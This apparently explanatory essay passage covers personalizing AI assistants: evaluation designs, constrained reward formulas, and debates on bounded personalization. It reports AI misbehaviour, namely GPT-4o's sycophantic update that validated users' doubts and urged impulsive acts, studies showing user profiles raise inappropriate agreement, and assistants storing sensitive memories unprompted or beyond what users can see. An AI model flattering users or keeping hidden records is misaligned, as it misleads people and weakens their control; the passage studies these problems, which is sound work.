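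The raters were not the users whose conversations they read, so they could tell whether an answer suited a description, but not whether the original user would have liked it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ideally the users themselves should judge this. The 54.6% is therefore a reason for caution about tests that rely on automated judges, but it doesn't estimate how often personalization disappoints its users.

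### A test that separates conflict from shift

A developer needs to know whether users want different answers and whether the system can still provide them after conditions change. A test can separate these questions by varying whether the users supplied training data, whether the prompts resemble those in training, and whether the test takes place soon after training or months later. In each of the eight combinations, users rate answers without knowing which system wrote them.

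The table shows invented results for four of the combinations, as the percentage of answers that users consider suitable.

| Users | Prompts | Period | Pooled model | Personalized | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Familiar | Earlier | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| New | Familiar | Earlier | 60% | 68% | 8 points |
| Known | New | Earlier | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Known | Familiar | Later | 60% | 63% | 3 points |

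The top row shows results without distribution shift. If personalized answers there are clearly better for known users than the best shared answer, those users have conflicting preferences that the system can serve.

A shift affects personalization to the extent that it changes the gain over the pooled model, rather than the personalized score alone. With new prompts, both systems' scores drop by ten points, so the gain is unchanged. The new prompts are harder, but the personalized system's information about each user remains just as useful. With new users, the pooled model's score stays the same and the gain drops from 20 points to 8, so the personalized system learns too little from the new users' adaptation data.

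The gain almost disappears in the later period, which suggests that the stored preferences are out of date. Running the later test with both the old profiles and updated ones would show whether updating restores the gain. It may not, since *HorizonBench* found that even strong models often missed changed preferences when they had all the relevant conversations.

The other four combinations show whether the shifts make each other worse. A new user who asks an unfamiliar question months after training faces all the shifts at once, and this may be the usual situation after launch.

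The pooled model is not a sufficient control by itself. The developer should also test:

- **The best shared answer.** As the grant example showed, the pooled model's favourite may be a poor choice for everyone to share.
- **A good prompt.** The same language model should receive the user's instructions or retrieved examples, drawn from the same data as the personalized system.
- **Another user's profile.** The system should run as usual, but with information about somebody else.

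Substituting another user's profile tests whether the system responds to the person, but only a comparison with the best shared answer shows whether personalization is worth doing. Suppose 80% of answers are suitable with the user's own profile, 76% with another user's and 60% from the pooled model. Most of the 20-point gain over the pooled model then comes from generally better answers, because another user's profile works nearly as well. Suppose instead that only 40% are suitable with another user's profile, and 78% of users like the best shared answer. The system then responds strongly to the profile but improves on the shared answer by only two points.

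The developer should also record the intermediate steps. If the reward model predicts choices well but changing the profile does not change the text, the ranking is not affecting the policy. If the text changes but users do not prefer it, better guidance will not help until the reward model learns something more relevant. Users should judge new responses from the system the developer intends to launch, because old response pairs cannot show response shift.

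Recruiting more people usually helps more than asking each person more questions. Suppose users prefer the personalized answer 55% of the time on average, and individual users' rates vary around this with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 100 users making ten comparisons each, the standard error is

√(0.15²/100 + 0.225/1,000) = 0.021

where 0.225 is the variance of a single user's choices. The 95% margin of error is about 4.2 points. Doubling the comparisons per user reduces it to 3.6 points, while doubling the number of users reduces it to 2.9. Treating the original 1,000 comparisons as if they came from 1,000 separate people would give a margin of 3.1 points and make the result look more certain than it is.

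### How an average can hide a loss

Suppose a personalized college assistant recognizes every high-income user but mistakes 35% of low-income users for high-income ones. The table compares its utility with that of an assistant that gives everyone the grant information.

| | High-income users (80%) | Low-income users (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the grant for everyone | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
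| Personalize | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

The average rises by 0.01 because a small gain for most users slightly outweighs a large loss for a few. More than a third of the students who need the grant information no longer receive it.

A win rate makes the change look even better. All high-income users prefer the personalized answer, so it wins 80% of comparisons. It ties in the 13% where low-income users still see the grant, and loses in only 7%. The win rate counts a high-income user's gain of 0.1 the same as a low-income user's loss of 1.

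Reporting results by income would reveal the problem here, but a developer often does not know which groups to compare. The developer should also report results for the worst-served tenth of users and the share of users who do worse than they would with the best shared answer. Since some users score badly by chance, the developer should use half of each user's ratings to find the worst-served users and the other half to measure how well the system serves them.

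## Setting limits on what users can change

Personalization can settle a disagreement between two students by giving each a different answer. But one student's wishes can also conflict with accuracy, with her own interests or with other people's. She may want to hear that she will probably win a full scholarship when she probably won't. She may ask for help to drop out at the end of a bad week and regret it by Monday. She may want a reference letter that looks as if her teacher wrote it, which would disadvantage applicants with real ones. A personal reward model that had learned her wishes perfectly would score what she asks for highest in all three cases.

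### Personal choice inside fixed constraints

A developer can divide an assistant's behaviour into three layers. Fixed constraints apply no matter what a user asks for. Defaults, such as giving a balanced account of a political dispute, apply until a user changes them. Everything else, such as tone or length, adapts to what the assistant has learned about the user.

In formal terms, the policy for user u maximizes

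average r(x, y, u) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to c_j(x, y) ≤ d_j for every constraint j

Here c_j measures something the developer wants to limit, such as whether a response contains a false claim, and d_j is the permitted level. The reward depends on u, but the constraints do not, so the user's wishes don't affect them. Facts about the user can still matter to a constraint, since a safe dose for an adult may be unsafe for a child, but these facts are part of the question x.

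If every single response has to satisfy the constraints, the best policy is the earlier formula with the forbidden responses removed:

π(y|x, u) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y, u)/β) for permitted y, and 0 for all others

Suppose the student asks about her chances of the scholarship, and β is 0.5.

| Answer | Reference model | Her reward | No constraint | False answers forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt and accurate | 50% | 0 | 6% | 14% |
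| Encouraging and accurate | 40% | 1 | 33% | 86% |
| Encouraging and false | 10% | 2 | 61% | 0% |

Unconstrained personalization raises the chance of a false answer from 10% to 61%. With a constraint, the student still gets the encouraging tone she likes more often than she would from the reference model.

A developer could instead subtract a penalty for false answers from the reward. A penalty of 1.7 reduces the rate of false answers to 5% for this student. But if another student's reward for the false answer is 4, he still gets it 74% of the time under the same penalty. The scale of a user's rewards is partly an accident of training, so the same penalty can allow different rates of false answers for different users. Limiting the average rate across all users fails too, because a system could keep it at 5% by giving false answers only to the one user in twenty who most wants them.

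Enforcing the constraint also requires a checker that recognises false answers. If the checker misses one in ten of them, the student still gets a false answer 14% of the time, more often than she would from the reference model without a checker. Personalization pushes the policy towards false answers that the checker misses.

### The case for bounded personalization

*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023; later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024) argues that language models were already personalized, but to the wrong people. Five contractors supplied half of the feedback data in one early project, and about 20 workers supplied 80% in another. Kirk and colleagues call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". Letting users shape the model would give them more control and a more useful assistant, but many of the benefits the paper lists come with a matching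 risk. For example, users are more likely to depend on a more useful assistant and to mistake a more empathetic one for a person.

Their proposal has three tiers. National or supranational bodies set restrictions that nobody can lift. The company that provides the model may add its own restrictions or requirements, and users make choices within those limits. For the college assistant, a law might forbid help with forged references, the company might require neutrality between colleges, and the student could choose the tone.

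Gârbacea also wants to limit personalization, but sets the limits by type of behaviour. Users can personalize style, tone, length, format and level of expertise. Personalization needs safeguards, such as transparency and user control, when it involves value-laden topics, sensitive content or vulnerable users. Accuracy, safety-critical information and the handling of content that harms others should stay the same for everyone. Her test is whether the behaviour mainly affects the user or affects other people.

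That test does not quite produce her list. A false answer about the scholarship mainly harms the student who asked for it, so the test would let users change accuracy along with tone and length. A further reason to keep accuracy fixed is that the student will use the answer to decide where to apply, and enjoying good news does not mean she has agreed to be misled.

Gârbacea answers several objections to personalization, some more convincingly than others. The objection about scale is the easiest to answer. She cites a system that serves thousands of adapters from one GPU, and written profiles or user vectors need even fewer resources.

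Another objection is that if everyone has a different assistant, people lose a shared standard to hold the developer to. Gârbacea replies that everyone still shares the fixed part. This reply works only if somebody can verify that they do, and personalization makes that harder. If a fault appears for one user profile in a thousand, an auditor who tests 100 random profiles has a 90% chance of missing it, and needs to test about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding it.

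She accepts that personalization can create filter bubbles, in which people mostly meet views they already hold. But she replies that shared models have the opposite fault, citing research in which prolonged use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. She would have the system satisfy preferences subject to a minimum diversity of viewpoints, which amounts to one more constraint c_j, though somebody would still have to decide which viewpoints count.

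Gârbacea's reply on manipulation is less convincing. Critics worry that a system that knows a person's values and weak spots can find arguments that person will not resist. She answers that imposing the majority's preferences on everyone is also manipulation, because it homogenizes people. But a shared default does not exploit knowledge of one individual, and users can discuss it with each other. Her proposed safeguards address the worry more directly, and include profiles that users can inspect and reset, and testers who try to push the system into harmful adaptations. Her position paper does not test whether these safeguards work.

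### Whether the majority loses anything

Gârbacea also claims that personalization is a "genuine Pareto improvement", meaning that it helps some users and harms none. She argues that users with minority preferences get much better service, while those who agree with the majority get service as good as before. The Pell Grant example shows how much this claim depends on what personalization is compared with. Suppose the assistant misreads the income of 5% of users in each group.

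| | High-income users (80%) | Low-income users (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ranking, which omits the grant | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Best shared answer, which includes it | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Personalized, 5% misread | 0.995 | 0.95 |

The claim of a Pareto improvement is nearly true compared with the pooled ranking, since the minority gains 0.95 and the majority loses only 0.005. Compared with the best shared answer, the majority gains and the minority loses. That loss falls on the one low-income student in twenty who hears nothing about the grant. The break-even error rates given earlier show when the average still rises, but a single misread user rules out a Pareto improvement, which requires that nobody loses.

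To find the low-income users, the assistant has to learn something about everyone's income, so high-income users lose some privacy and gain nothing. If each user would give up 0.02 of utility to keep that privacy, high-income users end up with a utility of 0.975, compared with 1.00 under the pooled model.

Gârbacea's evidence is that personalized models do 15–30% better on the LaMP benchmark, but an average gain cannot show that nobody lost.

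Personalization on request comes closest to her claim. Users who ask for nothing keep the shared answer and supply no data, and the assistant can hardly misread a student who types "tell me about grants". Some students won't know they can ask, so the shared answer still has to be good.

### Approval as a training signal

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when they need something else. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

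The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, if the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 2 points higher, the combined reward favors flattery once the thumbs signal has more than half the primary signal's weight.

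OpenAI's tests before launch missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none that could affect the launch tracked sycophancy. A small group of users seemed to like the new model in a trial. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because the users' feedback was positive. User approval had shaped both the training and the test, much as it would if developers judged a policy with the reward model used to train it. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

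This was one shared model with pooled feedback. A personal reward model that learns from one user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could be worse, because other people's ratings would no longer dilute that user's preference for agreement.

Human feedback does not always favour agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as a fault only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. They first measured how often people preferred the more agreeable of two responses, whether or not agreement was appropriate. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred response was more agreeable in 28.4% of pairs and less agreeable in 19.8%, with ties in the rest. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

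The datasets differed most in cases where agreeing with the user does harm. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters are closer to ordinary users rating a chatbot, so the result fits OpenAI's explanation. But the datasets also contain different questions and responses, so the way people gave their judgements may not explain the whole difference.

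Training with an AI judge instead of people can still make models agree with users inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring guides for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Without being asked to, it wrote a guide for supportiveness that rewarded responses validating the user's views. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, small models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained towards the opposite values. The researchers had picked the values most likely to have this effect, and 20 random values gave mixed results.

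### Whether profiles and histories make models agree more

OpenAI also reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Two later studies tested this directly.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, with an average of 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum whose users had judged that the person asking behaved badly. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile distilled from those conversations. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

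| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect on sycophancy than the full history it was based on. But the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction may matter more than the information. Conversations that had nothing to do with the student also raised sycophancy, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so length or unrelated text had some effect too.

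The same study examined whether models slant political explanations towards the user. Students rated, on a four-point scale, how well explanations of ten policy topics matched their own views. Giving the model a student's conversations as context did not significantly change the ratings by itself, but when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics, ratings rose by about a quarter to half a point.

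Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with invented users. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw inappropriate agreement, each aimed at a particular persona, and sent them to 14 models under different conditions.

| Context before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Matching one-paragraph profile | +7.0 points |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation with the same persona | +3.5 points |
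| Matching profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 points |
| Long conversation with a persona, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 points |
| Long technical conversation alone | −1.5 points |

Giving a model another persona's profile changed its agreement little, so the effect depends on the profile fitting the user. All 14 models agreed more when the profile matched the user, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

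The average here is far smaller than the largest effects on the students' dilemmas. The studies used different models, questions and definitions, so the sizes are not comparable, and neither measures how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use. In both, the largest average or individual increases came with a short profile, which is also the easiest way to personalize an assistant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding or rewriting the profile when a question calls for correction. The profile swap described earlier can check whether this works. Swapping profiles may change the tone of the answer, but it should not change the verdict on the user's claim.

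### What assistants remember and infer

A profile also reduces a user's privacy, even if it never changes an answer. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 80 ChatGPT users who had requested it under European law and donated it. The data contained 2,050 memory entries, which came from 65 of the users.

Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message with an explicit request such as "remember" or "store". ChatGPT created the other 96% unprompted, though the search for trigger words may have missed requests worded differently. OpenAI's policy allows ChatGPT to save useful details without being asked.

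OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks, but 28% of entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7% contained data from the law's specially protected categories, most often about health. Even if all 84 entries that users requested were in those categories, about 60 others in the same categories were saved without a request. Of the people with entries, 35% had health information stored. Of all entries, 52% described the user's psychology, such as a fear of failing at a major career decision.

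GPT-4o assigned these labels, and its labels for the legal categories matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time, so the percentages are approximate. Dash and colleagues also found that 84% of entries were directly grounded in what the user had said. That is reassuring about accuracy, but users may still not want accurate notes stored, especially about something like an illness.

Users can correct or delete only what they can see, so a "delete" button on a partial list gives less control than it seems to. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial assistants, found that detailed questioning revealed on average 21.2% more stored information than the memory pages open to users. In its basic test, Gemini and Copilot showed no stored memories.

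An assistant can also guess preferences from traits such as age, gender or nationality. Kirk and colleagues list "essentialism and profiling" as a risk, in which a system treats someone as a typical member of a group. The coffee experiment showed that group membership can be informative, but the differences within a group are often large. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another want detailed answers. A system that predicts preferences from group membership alone is right 60% of the time. In the earlier one-weight example, a single choice by the user gave an equally accurate prediction, and a second matching choice raised the accuracy to 66%.

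A careless click misleads the system once, while a stereotype gives the same people the wrong answer every time the trait seems relevant. There is little direct evidence on how often assistants stereotype users. Jain and colleagues found no significant link between sycophancy and students' gender or politics, but with 38 participants they could have detected only large differences, and they were not testing for stereotyped answers. Gârbacea warns that a system can also make the reverse inference, deducing someone's health, finances or sexual orientation from harmless-looking preferences. Leaving those traits off the profile form therefore does not stop the system from inferring them.

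### How OpenAI and Anthropic draw the line

The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, separates root-level rules, which users cannot change, from defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI explains in a companion article that if a user asks for help making a bomb, the model should follow the safety rule. There are two kinds of default: user-level principles, which a user has to override explicitly, and guidelines, which can give way to what the context implies.

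OpenAI updated the document on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the company removed most of its detailed style rules, reasoning that style should follow each user's preferences. It also added a section on using context, memory and personalization proportionately. For example, when comparing job offers, the model may use a preference for predictable hours that the user mentioned before, as long as it states the assumption and lets the user correct it.

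Objectivity is a firmer default. Users may ask for a particular slant, but the model should not infer one from what it thinks they want to hear. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once said "I'm a committed Democrat" asks about a Supreme Court decision, and the model should give an even-handed summary. In principle, this rules out the political mirroring that Jain and colleagues measured, but OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

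Anthropic relies more on judgement. Its constitution for Claude contains a few hard constraints, such as never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic says such rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but work badly in situations their writers did not foresee. For most other behaviour, it explains its reasons and expects Claude to apply them. Discussing sycophancy, Anthropic's Amanda Askell told Axios that saying something hard to hear, without being harsh, can be a way of caring for a person (*How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026).

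Users can predict what an explicit override will do, and auditors can test it, but it may not fit an unusual case. A model that uses judgement can adapt to that case, but it may lean towards agreeing with the user if it sees their profile while deciding.

Limits are hardest to set when a user wants to restrict her own later choices, as Alice did with unhealthy food. Suppose a student tells the assistant not to let her order sweets on impulse, and a week later asks for a lava cake. Under OpenAI's rules, a later instruction outranks an earlier one from the same person. The model should remind her of the earlier request, then order the cake if she says she still wants it.

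The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, calls this a valid option but thinks users should also be able to set a firmer lock that takes real effort to undo. He has a point, since one extra sentence is little protection against the impulse she was worried about. But a firm lock requires the assistant to follow her earlier instruction over her current one, even though she may know more now, for example that she is ordering for a guest.

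A waiting period she chooses in advance would be a reasonable compromise. With a one-day delay, the lock would outlast most cravings and she could still remove it. The same delay would be a bad idea for a rule against messaging her brother, because she might urgently need to reach him that evening.
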